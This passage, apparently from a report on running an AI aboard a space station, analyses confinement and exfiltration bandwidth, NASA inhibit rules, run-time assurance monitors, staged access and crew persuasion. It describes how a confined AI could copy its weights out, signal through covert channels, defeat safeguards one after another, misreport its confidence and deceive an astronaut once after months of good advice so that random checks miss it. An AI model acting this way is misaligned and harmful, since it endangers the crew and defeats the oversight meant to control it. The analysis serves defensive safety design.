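Lampson's remedies all have drawbacks. He finds total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, "quite impractical". Outsiders could instead hold constant everything the program might vary, if necessary by slowing it down or giving it dummy work. On a station, where electricity is already scarce, that could mean a computer that draws the same power whether it is busy or idle. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate takes fewer resources.

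He also requires a confined program to keep no memory from one use to the next. An assistant that looks up pages in a manual could follow that rule, but an AI that shares the crew's work for six months could hardly do its job if it forgot everything between conversations.

### How long would it take to copy the model out?

Limiting the link's data rate works best against the largest thing an AI might send, a copy of itself. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits, takes up 4 × 10¹² bits, or 500 gigabytes. The time to send it is that number of bits divided by the link's data rate.

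The headline Ku-band rate of 600 megabits a second slightly overstates what users get. In *ISS Higher Rate Communications Upgrades*, the plan for the 2019 improvement, Roberts (2016) expects 517 of those megabits to be available for users' data and the link to work for about 85% of each orbit. The ISS began with a temporary system that sent only about 20 kilobits a second to the ground, according to *Early Communication System (ECOMM) for ISS*.

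| Route to Earth | Rate | Time for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ku-band, headline rate | 600 megabits a second | 1.9 hours |
| Ku-band, usable rate with gaps in coverage | 517 megabits a second, 85% of the time | 2.5 hours |
| S-band, all of it | 192 kilobits a second | 241 days |
| The early ISS system, all of it | 20.48 kilobits a second | 6.2 years |
| S-band, a 1% share | 1.92 kilobits a second | 66 years |
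| A covert channel, for illustration | 1 bit a second | About 127,000 years |

An AI with sole use of the station's Ku-band link could send a copy of itself to Earth in an afternoon. Over S-band, the transfer would take eight months and displace the crew's voice calls and the station's measurements, which controllers would certainly notice. Keeping the AI off Ku-band is therefore enough to make copying by radio impractical, and the crew can still use Ku-band from other computers. A memory card is a more serious worry, because even if an astronaut didn't carry it home for six months, it would arrive before the S-band transmission finished.

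A slow channel can still carry short messages. A 16-character password is 128 bits, so even the covert channel in the table would send it in about two minutes. One well-chosen instruction from the AI to a person or program on Earth might do more damage than a copy of its weights that nobody had the hardware to run.

The calculation also assumes that the only copy of the weights is in orbit. Developers train large models in data centres on Earth and would have good reason to keep a copy there in case the station's computer failed. A thief would then try to steal that copy first. The developer could delete every copy on the ground, but it would lose its backup, and everybody else would have to take its word that no copy remained. If a copy stays on Earth, keeping the weights in orbit protects only what the AI has learned aboard. Confinement can still stop the running AI from acting on Earth's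 networks, and a stored copy cannot act on them unless someone runs it.

### The worm of 2008

Malicious software has already travelled from Earth to the ISS. Computerworld's *Malware infects space station laptops* (2008) reports that on 25 July 2008, antivirus software detected a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, on at least one laptop aboard the station. The worm, W32.Gammima.AG, was presumably not written to target space stations. It steals passwords for online games and spreads through removable media, according to Malik's *Space Station Computers Catch Virus in Orbit*.

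A worm reached the space station even though NASA had checked and cleaned its Windows computers before launch and those on the station had no direct internet connection, according to Dark Reading's *W32.Gammima.AG found on orbiting network, but nobody's saying how it got there*. Scientific American's *Game-playing astronauts infect NASA computers with virus* lists a software download, a personal flash card and a USB device as suspected sources. A NASA spokesman told Malik that other viruses had reached the station before.

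The case is good evidence that orbit is not a barrier in itself. It is weaker evidence that an AI could get down, since carrying a program up on a card doesn't show that it could return, and NASA may have tightened its procedures since. The worm also never reached the computers that command the station. *Computer Virus Discovered on ISS* (Cowing, 2008) quotes a NASA review which concluded that it never threatened them. The separation between computers inside the station held after the precautions on the ground had failed, but a program that steals game passwords is a much weaker test of that separation than an AI looking for a way through might be.

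In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had reached external systems from test environments meant to isolate them.

### Which version can be isolated, and what would it cost?

An offline assistant is easy to isolate. Engineers could run it on a computer with no network connection and load the manuals from media that never leave the station. If it needed live measurements, they could supply them through hardware that passes data in only one direction. The crew would read its answers on a screen and still have their own radio, email and phone calls. They would lose some convenience, because they could not ask it to prepare messages for Earth as the cosmonauts do with GigaChat. Each such message would be what Lampson calls a legitimate channel, in which a program can hide information.

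Engineers cannot completely isolate an AI that operates station equipment, because people on the ground also monitor and command that equipment. If the AI turns down a heater, the temperature data sent to Houston changes. If it moves an outside light or a robot arm, the movement may appear in NASA's live internet video. Engineers could restrict the AI to a short list of slow commands, so that these effects carry far too little information to transmit a model's weights. Eliminating the effects would require hiding the equipment's state from the specialists who protect the crew.

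The confined trial needs isolation most. A developer could prevent the AI from copying itself by radio, without cutting off the crew, by running it on its own computer with no link to any network. No memory card that had touched that computer would return to Earth. Monitoring the AI is harder, because specialists on Earth would want to read its conversations as they happened, and this would give the AI a way to send them messages. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends great care even with log files once a system is intelligent enough. The developer could keep the logs aboard until the trial ended, but would then lose the outside oversight that makes low Earth orbit attractive. Sending the logs down during the trial would keep that oversight, but the AI's words would reach Earth every day.

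Long use weakens the case further. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) treats isolation as the third of four layers of defence and expects any confinement to fail eventually. He therefore recommends using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. He calculates that if each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, there is a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 questions without one. Seven astronauts who each asked 20 questions a day for six months would ask about 25,000, and their chance of avoiding a disastrous error would be 8%. The error rate is only an illustration, and real risks would not be independent from one question to the next. Even so, an AI that worked alongside a crew all day would be used far more often than he recommends.

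For stricter isolation, a developer could ask the agencies to cut all communication between the station and Earth throughout the trial. But if another cooling pump failed, the crew would have to deal with it without the 80 experts or their records, and no responsible agency would accept that. The isolation would also be incomplete, because the astronauts could carry information from the AI when they returned to Earth.

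## Which station systems could an AI be allowed to control?

The crew's safety depends on which equipment the AI can command, because cutting it off from Earth does not protect the people who live with it. Space agencies long ago set rules for how far ordinary software may command equipment around a crew. They had much simpler programs in mind, but their rules cover a good part of the question.

### How the rules rank harm

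NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) applies to everything that flies to the station. Engineers first assess how badly an item could hurt someone if it went wrong, which determines how many failures it must withstand without causing that harm.

| Severity | Typical harm | What the design has to survive | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A bruise or a superficial burn; loss of a minor piece of equipment | No set number of failures | The supplier's own good practice |
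| Critical | An injury that needs a crewmate's help or a doctor's advice; loss of a major module that the station can survive without | Any one failure or operator error | Two |
| Catastrophic | A disabling or fatal injury; loss of the station or of a crew's ship | Any two failures, two errors, or one of each | Three |

*Fault tolerance* is the number of failures or mistakes a system can suffer without causing a given harm. For actions that would be dangerous at the wrong time, engineers get fault tolerance from *inhibits*, independent barriers that must all be removed before the action can occur. A docked ship's thruster might have a switch that cuts its power, a relay that arms it and a valve that holds back the fuel. If the relay fails and an operator throws the switch by mistake, the valve still keeps the thruster from firing.

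Equipment that has to keep running, such as the scrubber that removes carbon dioxide from the air, needs a spare rather than inhibits. Under NASA's guidance on software safety, analysts therefore sort functions into those that must work and those that must not, and check that the software leaves the inhibits independent of one another. If one program can operate the switch, the relay and the valve, the thruster effectively has only one barrier.

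NASA (2023) requires its crewed spacecraft in general to tolerate at least one failure, a lower minimum than the ISS rule. The craft must also survive one inadvertent action by an operator, even after something else has failed. NASA defines an operator as a human, so the rules would treat an AI that ran the heaters as software, even though it would be doing an operator's job. NASA writes that with complex programs it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". It therefore requires the spacecraft to be able to limit the damage when critical software misbehaves, however well the software did in testing.

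The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. NASA does not count choosing from options generated by the automatic guidance as manual steering of the spacecraft. By the same standard, choosing from options generated by an AI would not count either.

More detailed rules apply to the software itself. Under NASA's *SWE-134*, safety-critical software must start in a known safe state, reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order, and require at least two independent actions to override it. Computers that control equipment on the ISS must also meet the minimum requirements in NASA's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements*. Engineers are largely left to work out how to meet all these requirements, and NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2023) acknowledges that the human-rating rules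 give them little guidance.

### Could a language model be one of the barriers?

Suppose a vent valve has two physical inhibits, and its designers propose a language model as the third. The model would read every command to open the valve and block any that made no sense in the circumstances. It would probably catch some mistakes that a switch cannot, because a switch works the same way regardless of why someone wants the valve open.

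The model still shouldn't count as one of the three controls, because each control has to be verifiable. Software that controls a hazard is safety-critical by NASA's definition, so the model would have to meet the rules it was meant to help satisfy. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, put the standard for civil aircraft electronics at about one catastrophic fault in a billion, which engineers usually count in flight hours. Testing alone cannot get near that. If testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need three billion hours without a failure. Even a much weaker standard would require more trials than anyone is likely to run. The trials would also have to resemble real operating conditions, because an assurance argument holds only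 in the context it was made for, as Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy*.

Using several copies of the model to check commands helps less if they make the same mistakes, which is likely because copies share their weights and an input that fools one may well fool the others. Suppose each of three copies wrongly passes one dangerous command in 100. If even a tenth of those mistakes are common to all three, all three will pass about one dangerous command in 1,000, compared with one in a million if their mistakes were independent. NASA warns of the same problem in hardware, where identical spares can all fail in the same unexpected conditions, and different ones can fail together if their power runs through one conduit. Models from different companies would be better than copies, but it is hard to say how much better, since companies train them on much of the same text.

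One could reasonably object that this holds a model to a standard that people have not been shown to meet. NASA already accepts operating procedures as controls, and nobody has shown that an astronaut with a checklist errs less than once in a billion hours. This is partly answered by NASA's order of preference, which puts procedures last, after safer design, safety devices and warnings. A model with a long safety record might one day deserve a place alongside procedures. But the astronaut is usually there to check the machine, and replacing her with a model would remove a check that differs in kind from all the others in the chain.

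The problem is harder when the AI sends the commands. Counting failures works for hardware because one broken relay doesn't deliberately disable another. An AI might look for the next safeguard to defeat, as Spartacus did with the reactor in Hogan's novel. A cautious reviewer could allow for this by treating the AI's misbehaviour as one failure and assuming that it then sends the worst sequence of commands its access permits. The design has to survive that failure and one more. If a catastrophic hazard has three inhibits, the AI may therefore control at most one.

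A model could still watch the valve as a fourth layer. The risk is that someone later decides the station can do without one of the other three.

### Two accidents with no AI involved

Computers with no aims of their own have already caused an ISS crew to evacuate half the station and have turned the whole station over.

On 14 January 2015, controllers in Houston saw pressure rise in a water loop that cools the American side of the station, and then what looked like a rise in cabin pressure. Together these could mean that ammonia, which can kill a crew quickly, was leaking in from the external cooling system. The six people aboard put on masks, moved into the Russian segment and closed the hatch, while controllers shut down non-essential equipment on the American side. There was no leak. NASA traced the alarm to a transient error message from one of the relay computers that pass data between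 the station's systems, and restarting the computer cleared the fault. The crew went back in after about 11 hours, wearing masks until they had sampled the air.

Nobody was hurt, and everyone acted correctly on the data they had. Even a very clever AI with the same data would have had no better grounds for judgement, unless it could compare them with a sensor that didn't report through the same relay. An AI that had argued against evacuating would have been right that day, but it might have drawn a bad lesson from that. A false alarm wastes a day's work, whereas a real leak could kill six people, so the crew should leave even if the chance of a real leak is one in 1,000.

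In the second, more violent accident, Russia's Nauka laboratory docked with the station on 29 July 2021 and about three hours later began firing its thrusters as if to back away. Vladimir Solovyov, of the Russian company Energia, blamed a brief software failure that let through a direct command to fire the engines for a withdrawal. Controllers fired thrusters on another Russian module and a docked cargo ship to push back. They had no control over the station's orientation for about 45 minutes and lost contact with the crew twice, for several minutes each time.

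NASA first said the station had swung by 45 degrees. Zebulon Scoville, the flight director on duty, later told the New York Times that it had turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half rotations, at up to roughly half a degree a second. He also said nobody could send Nauka a command until the station next came within range of a ground station in Russia. The thrusters eventually stopped, possibly because they had run out of fuel. NASA said the seven crew members had never been in immediate danger.

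Inhibits exist to prevent events like a thruster firing while docked. Solovyov did not say how many stood between that command and the engines, but his explanation does show that one wrong command with the right authority was enough. A hand switch inside the module could have cut the engines while the ground was out of range. A good AI aboard might have done the same, but people would have had to trust it.

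### How long would people have to object?

The fault in Nauka's software was so serious because thrusters act fast. Other equipment causes damage slowly enough for a person to notice and stop it. The clearest example is the equipment that removes carbon dioxide, because the gas builds up gradually when it fails.

Four people breathe out about four kilograms of the gas a day, which fills 2.2 cubic metres. If an AI shuts down the scrubbers of a station with 400 cubic metres of air, the level rises by 2.2/400, or about 0.55 percentage points a day. The number of days until it reaches a given limit is

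(limit − starting level) / 0.55.

Carbon dioxide rises from 0.3% of the air to 2%, where headaches and laboured breathing are likely, in about three days. It reaches 4%, which American workplace authorities treat as immediately dangerous to life, after nearly a week. The crew in the earlier example, who needed up to four and a half hours to diagnose a failed unit, would have had plenty of time. People on the ground could discuss the shutdown and wait until the next day to decide whether to veto it.

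The margin shrinks with more people or less air. With seven people, the same station would reach 4% in just under four days. A ten-cubic-metre capsule with four people would reach it in about four hours. Carbon dioxide can also collect around a sleeping astronaut's face if the fans stop, even when the cabin average is fine, because warm breath doesn't rise without gravity.

All these times are counted from when someone notices the hazard. If the crew get their only carbon dioxide reading through the AI, or if the sensor has stuck at 0.3%, three days can pass before anyone asks why the whole crew has headaches. A slow hazard leaves time for a veto only if people can detect it with an instrument that the AI neither reads out nor controls.

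A vent valve is very different. If the same station had an open vent five centimetres across, and air escaped through it freely, the pressure would fall by 30% in about six minutes, to roughly what it is on a 3,000-metre mountain. A crew that heard the alarm might find and close the vent in that time, but ground control could do little to help.

| Equipment | How fast a wrong command does harm | Who could stop it in time |
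|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide scrubbers | Days, on a full-size station | The crew or the ground |
| Heaters and power to experiments | Usually hours | The crew or the ground |
| Vent valve, 5 cm across | About six minutes for 30% of the pressure | The crew, if they are awake and near it |
| Thrusters | At Nauka's peak rate, 45 degrees in 90 seconds | An automatic cut-off, or a very quick crew |
| Alarms | A crew may have seconds or minutes to put on masks | Nobody, if the alarm never sounds |

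Alarms need their own rule because a false alarm makes the crew lose some work, as in 2015, but silencing a real one could kill them. It seems reasonable to let an AI sound alarms but never silence them. Frequent false alarms can still be dangerous. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which they led pilots to turn off critical warning systems, so an AI that often raised false alarms could leave a crew about as exposed as one that never sounded an alarm.

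### Run-time assurance

No person can check a thruster command every tenth of a second, so a complex controller can handle fast equipment only if the check is automatic and simple enough for engineers to verify. Run-time assurance provides this check. It took control back from the Navy's learned software when the Astrobee robot drifted off course on its way to dock.

It works as a loop:

1. The complex controller looks at the state of the system, *x* (position, speed, temperature and so on), and proposes a command, *u*_des.
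2. The monitor predicts the state to which that command would lead.
3. If the predicted state is inside a safe set, *C*, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the monitor discards the command and a verified backup controller issues its own, *u*_b.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, write the switching condition in this form:

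*u*_act(*x*) = *u*_des(*x*) if the predicted state is in *C*, and *u*_b(*x*) otherwise.

Engineers define *C*, the set of safe states, by a list of functions *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, one for each constraint. A state is safe when all of these functions are zero or more.

The monitor's protection depends almost entirely on choosing those functions well. Suppose a robot is drifting towards a wall at *v* = 0.2 metres per second, and its fans can slow it by at most *a* = 0.02 metres per second each second. It needs *v*²/2*a*, or one metre, to stop. If *d* is its distance from the wall, a sensible safety function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*. At 1.1 metres, *h* is 0.1 and the robot is safe. If the learned controller then issues a command to hold that speed for another second, the robot would end up 0.9 metres from the wall, where *h* is −0.1 and braking could no longer prevent a collision. The monitor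 therefore brakes at once, and the robot stops ten centimetres from the wall. A rule that only forbade touching the wall would have allowed the command.

The monitor can fail if its distance sensor is wrong. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too far, it shows one metre when the wall is 70 centimetres away. The monitor brakes as designed, but the robot still hits the wall at about 0.11 metres a second. Engineers have to add the sensor's worst likely error to the margin, or give the monitor a second sensor of a different type.

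Another version of the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed command that satisfies every constraint, so the robot would slow a little earlier and carry on with its task. This makes interruptions less disruptive but requires more computation.

Run-time assurance has a good record in one demanding use, the US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. Auto GCAS involves no machine learning, and the complex controller that can't be verified is the human pilot. Hobbs and Li think run-time assurance is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until someone can prove more about neural networks.

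The Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year STARS programme tried to combine the method with learned controllers for satellites flying close together. Hobbs and colleagues built filters for 14 safety constraints at once, such as keeping a safe distance, staying charged, pointing sensors away from the Sun and not drifting into a collision if the thrusters fail. In a laboratory where drones imitated satellites, the controller performed its task and stayed within its limits despite disturbances. On processors like those used in space, the networks and most versions of the filter took well under two milliseconds per decision, fast enough to run ten times a second.

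That is encouraging on the engineering, but nothing in the programme flew in orbit, and the team left testing its control screen with experienced operators to future work. Two details would be a concern if the design were copied for a station. First, controllers that trained with the safety filter but received no penalty when it intervened came to rely on it in risky situations. If the filter fails, such a controller is worse than one trained without it, so the controller and filter no longer count as independent protections. Second, the control screen lets an operator reorder the constraints, change their limits or turn them off. That flexibility makes sense on a satellite mission, but on a station anyone with access to the screen controls the inhibits, so the AI must not have access.

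Researchers at Stanford and the STARS team also tried to do without a filter by proving directly that a neural network was safe. They proved that a network docking a spacecraft in two dimensions would always bring it in without a crash from anywhere in a bounded region. The proof covers a small network with simple physics, which is very far from a language model.

The method also can't check what the AI says to the crew, because engineers can write *h* for a distance, a temperature or a battery's charge, but not for a sentence. A monitor can block the AI's order to open a valve. But if the AI persuades an astronaut to open the valve by hand, the monitor has nothing to compare with the safe set until the pressure starts to fall.

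### A ladder of access

A developer could grant an AI access to each piece of equipment separately, in five steps. Asking whether the AI is safe enough to "run the station" makes little sense, because hazards develop at very different speeds and some checks are much stronger than others.

| Step | Real systems at or near it | What it must be shown to withstand | And if a sensor is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
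| Read data | AEGIS, target-picking software for Mars rovers, in its first trials | Any attempt to write back through the data feed | The AI's records should show that it noticed the conflict |
| Advise | Space Llama, Wukong AI, GigaChat, NASA's medical assistant | Confident bad advice, given to a tired crew | It should ask for a second reading before it suggests anything hard to undo |
| Act with approval | The STARS control screen, in the laboratory | Misleading summaries, and any difference between the command approved and the command sent | The person who approves has a separate instrument |
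| Act within limits | Both Astrobee trials; the Curiosity rover's automatic driving | The worst sequence of permitted commands, a failed monitor, and a sudden loss of the AI | The monitor has its own sensors and a margin for their errors |
| Act freely | Remote Agent on the Deep Space One probe; no system on a crewed station | Everything, including situations nobody has listed | No outside check remains |

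Where some of these systems belong is debatable, but the gap at the top is real. Remote Agent controlled its uncrewed spacecraft without human supervision for a combined 24 hours after the probe's launch in 1998, according to Hobbs and colleagues. In 2005, the DART spacecraft collided with a satellite it was supposed to find and approach without help from the ground.

AEGIS is a good model for giving an AI control gradually. Hobbs and colleagues describe how operators first let it decide what to do, stopped it before it acted, and compared its choices with their own. They let it carry out more of the process as their confidence grew. An AI on a station could shadow the crew in the same way for months, reading the same measurements and recording what it would have done about the heaters. Curiosity illustrates the fourth step, with separate fault protection that checks the rover eight times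 a second as it drives and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far.

At the fourth step, a series of commands is a bigger worry than any single command. An AI that may change a fan's speed by 5% at a time can stop the fan with 20 permitted commands, so the limits have to apply to the total change as well as to each command. The equipment must also stay safe if the AI becomes unavailable halfway through a job. NASA already requires equipment to stay safe when it loses power or another station service, unless the programme has agreed to guarantee that service. An AI that balanced the cabin's temperature and air flow would be such a service, and the crew would need a simpler fallback mode for running those systems with the AI off.

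Hobbs and colleagues proposed a scale for American space agencies to judge when an AI is ready for the next step. It has two parts, each with nine levels. The first rates the technology, from a bare idea at level 1, through realistic real-time tests at level 5, to a record of success on several missions at level 9. The second rates trust. The system's performance must be acceptable and understandable to its designer, then to a tester, then to an operator in a simulation (level 5), in real operations (level 7) and in conditions known to cause errors (level 8). Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept the system. High trust in a system with low technical readiness is overconfidence, while low trust in a highly ready system leaves a good tool underused.

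The second part is a useful check on companies' claims about their systems. Space Llama's level 8, for example, is on NASA's ordinary scale, which rates only the technology, whereas trust level 7 requires an operator to have used the system in its real setting. But a system that behaves well only because it is being observed could reach every level, since each is based on its past performance.

On present evidence, an AI operator might reasonably control heaters, lights and power to experiments within set limits. It could propose changes to the scrubbers and wait for a person to approve them, since waiting adds almost no risk when the danger is days away. For thrusters and vents, it should at most give advice, and the commands should come from simpler software that engineers can verify, with inhibits that the AI cannot change. These limited powers would still cover a fair share of the routine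 work that would make an AI operator useful.

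## What could the AI do through the crew?

Astronauts can open valves by hand, plug in cables and turn off monitors, so an AI that controls no equipment can still bring about any of these if someone follows its advice. The crew passes on what the AI says, so if it convinces a tired astronaut that a healthy sensor is faulty, ground control hears about the fault from a person it trusts. Astronauts can also reopen communication routes that engineers have closed. An AI without a radio might have a good reason to ask for a memory card, such as saving repair notes for the next crew.

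### What would it learn about the crew?

Designers of AI companions for crews want them to learn a great deal about their users. The review *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025) describes a proposal for voice assistants that would judge astronauts' wellbeing from their speech and faces, play games with them and listen to their troubles. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, present a companion with an animated face for volunteers on simulated space missions. It remembers what users have confided to build a "shared history" with them, and also guides them through spacewalk procedures.

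Agencies normally keep such confidences separate from operations. In HERA, a NASA habitat where volunteers spend 45 days, crews have private weekly conferences with psychologists, doctors and their families, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*. An AI on a space station could end up with access to much of what the crew say in private, although most versions of the proposal require very little of that access.

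| Access | Offline assistant | Station operator | Confined trial | What the AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Not needed for repairs, but hard to prevent | Not needed | Likely, if the developer wants to see how it treats people | Learn who is lonely, tired or resentful |
| Medical records | Only if it gives medical advice | Not needed | Only if the trial includes medical work | Learn who is ill or in pain |
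| Schedules | Reads them | Reads them and proposes changes | Reads them and may propose changes | Know who will be alone or asleep, and influence it |
| Messages to families | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Influence people on Earth in an astronaut's name |
| Messages to ground control | Could draft them, as GigaChat does | Status reports | Logs, if specialists follow the trial live | Shape what specialists believe about the station |

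Drafting the crew's messages could hide signs of stress, even though it looks like the most harmless of these jobs. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved et al., 2023) found that the structure of what cosmonauts on the ISS said to mission control varied with their workload and stress. Specialists can therefore learn something about how a crew is coping from the way it talks, but messages written by an AI may all sound equally calm.

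### How persuasive are current models?

The best recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a person and weren't told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

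The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, scored lower than the AI systems even though they had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

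The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. More worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

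But when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after four and a half months.

Testing whether people come to depend on an AI takes more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of several versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal calculations so that some versions acted warm and encouraged a relationship, while others were cold and formal. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

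Warm versions of the AI increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with cold ones. They increased reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, by only 2.7 points. Discussing personal matters rather than politics increased reliance by 8.6 points. Memory made little difference. Nearly a quarter of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A month of warm conversation did not measurably improve participants' mental health or social lives.

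### From strangers online to astronauts

An astronaut should be harder to mislead than these participants. She knows her adviser is an AI and that people aboard have reason to be careful with it. Her questions are mostly about equipment, so she can often check the answer with an instrument, which nobody can do with an opinion about British policy. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

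Knowing that the adviser is an AI may not protect the crew much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The AI's influence may also build up over a mission. If the effect of one conversation fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, shrinking by the same percentage each month, half of it would remain after about three and a half months. Real decay is probably faster at first, but an astronaut would talk to the AI again the next morning. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

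Changes in policy opinions are also a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. A person who moves 13 points on a scale about taxation risks nothing, and the donation cost only £1. An astronaut who connected a forbidden cable would be breaking a rule that might protect her life. The experiments make it credible that an AI could change what a crew believes about a borderline case, such as whether a strange reading can wait until morning, but they are much weaker evidence that it could talk someone into an act she knew was forbidden.

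### What isolation does to a crew

Mars-500 confined six men in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tested the men's mood and alertness every week and reported the results in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. The crew finished the mission without a serious breakdown, and its average mood was good. But one man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and another slept badly and made most of the errors on the alertness test. Only two of the six showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress.

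The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. Two of the men accounted for 85% of all the conflicts, so the averages understate how hard the mission was for a few. The number of conflicts with mission control halved in the second part of the mission, but this may have been because the crew had stopped asking for things. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes how the crew told the ground less about its problems and made more decisions alone, which sometimes left controllers unable to give useful advice.

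The same "detachment" appeared in SIRIUS-19, a four-month simulation with three women and three men. The crew made 320 phone calls to mission control in the first ten days and only 34 in the last ten, when they could again talk without delay. They also reported fewer problems and made fewer requests, while growing closer to one another.

Antarctic winters are often worse. At Concordia, a French-Italian station, loneliness, paranoid thoughts and conflict increased over ten months while cohesion fell, according to *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* reports that 30% of winter staff saw at least moderate personal conflict in the first month and 73% in the sixth, although depression and anxiety scores on several questionnaires did not change.

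A crew can also do well in isolation. Four volunteers left a simulated Mars base in Houston on 31 October 2026 after 378 days. They could reach family and friends only through delayed email and spent two weeks with no contact, according to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026). The medical officer, Ellen Ellis, says in NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. This is one person's account in NASA's own publicity, but it fits with the closeness that developed in SIRIUS-19.

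None of these studies measured whether isolation makes a crew rely more on an AI, and the effect probably varies. An astronaut who has fallen out with her crewmates may welcome an AI that is always available and patient. A crew that finds mission control slow and unhelpful has a practical reason to ask the AI instead. But a close-knit crew may need no other company, and someone with paranoid thoughts may suspect the AI of reporting to Houston. In the COSMIC pilot, users rated the companion 4.4 for friendliness but only 2.2 for trustworthiness on the same scale, which is a small sign of such caution.

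Isolation probably makes the crew rely more on the AI, especially the members who are coping worst. The effect should be weaker on a station in low Earth orbit, where the crew can talk to the ground live and call home. It would grow if a developer cut those links to confine the AI more tightly, because the AI would then replace some of the company the crew had lost.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation

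An AI can harm a crew even when it is trying to help. Hobbs and Li summarise research finding that people tend to assume automation is perfect until they see it make a mistake, and then quickly lose trust in it. They may also rely on it more when they are overworked. The danger is greatest with a model that is nearly always right, because the crew gets little practice catching its errors.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer one time in 20. The crew learns to check everything and catches 95% of the errors, so one answer in 400 misleads them. A better model is wrong only one time in 200, but the crew relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, so about one answer in 220 misleads them. In this example, whose figures are invented but not outlandish, the better model misleads the crew nearly twice as often.

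The usual remedy is to help people judge when to trust the system. Wang wants AI systems for deep space to state their confidence and assumptions and to let people inspect their reasoning. The crew could also check a random tenth of the AI's answers, including ones that look obviously right, to keep an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

Deliberate manipulation defeats both measures. An AI with an aim that the crew would reject could misreport its confidence. It could also give excellent advice for months, then mislead an astronaut once, when it mattered most. Checking a random tenth of its answers would miss a single lie nine times out of ten, and the good results before then would increase the crew's trust. The AI would have a stronger incentive to win people over if an astronaut's judgement decided its reward.

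The crew will almost certainly over-rely on the AI to some extent, whereas manipulation requires a model that aims to manipulate them and can hide that aim. In a few "AI-box" role-plays, beginning in 2002, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some of his opponents to let him out, but the transcripts are private and the evidence is only anecdotal.

### What could protect the crew?

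The AI may need to persuade only one person. Suppose, for illustration, that during a six-month stay it has a 5% chance of talking any given astronaut into a forbidden act, and that the astronauts decide independently. With seven people aboard, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

If a consequential act requires two people, for example by needing a key from each, the AI has to persuade both. The chance that at least two of the seven give in is about 4%. This is the most effective of the remedies and takes away little privacy, but it works only if the second person checks the facts without asking the same AI or reading its summary. The 4% also treats each person's decision as independent, whereas in a close crew the first person to believe the AI will argue its case to a friend. The rule takes time in an emergency and can insult an experienced astronaut who has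 to fetch a colleague before touching a valve. The colleague may also be asleep. During a fifth of the Mars-500 mission, two men with unusual sleeping patterns were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others were asleep.

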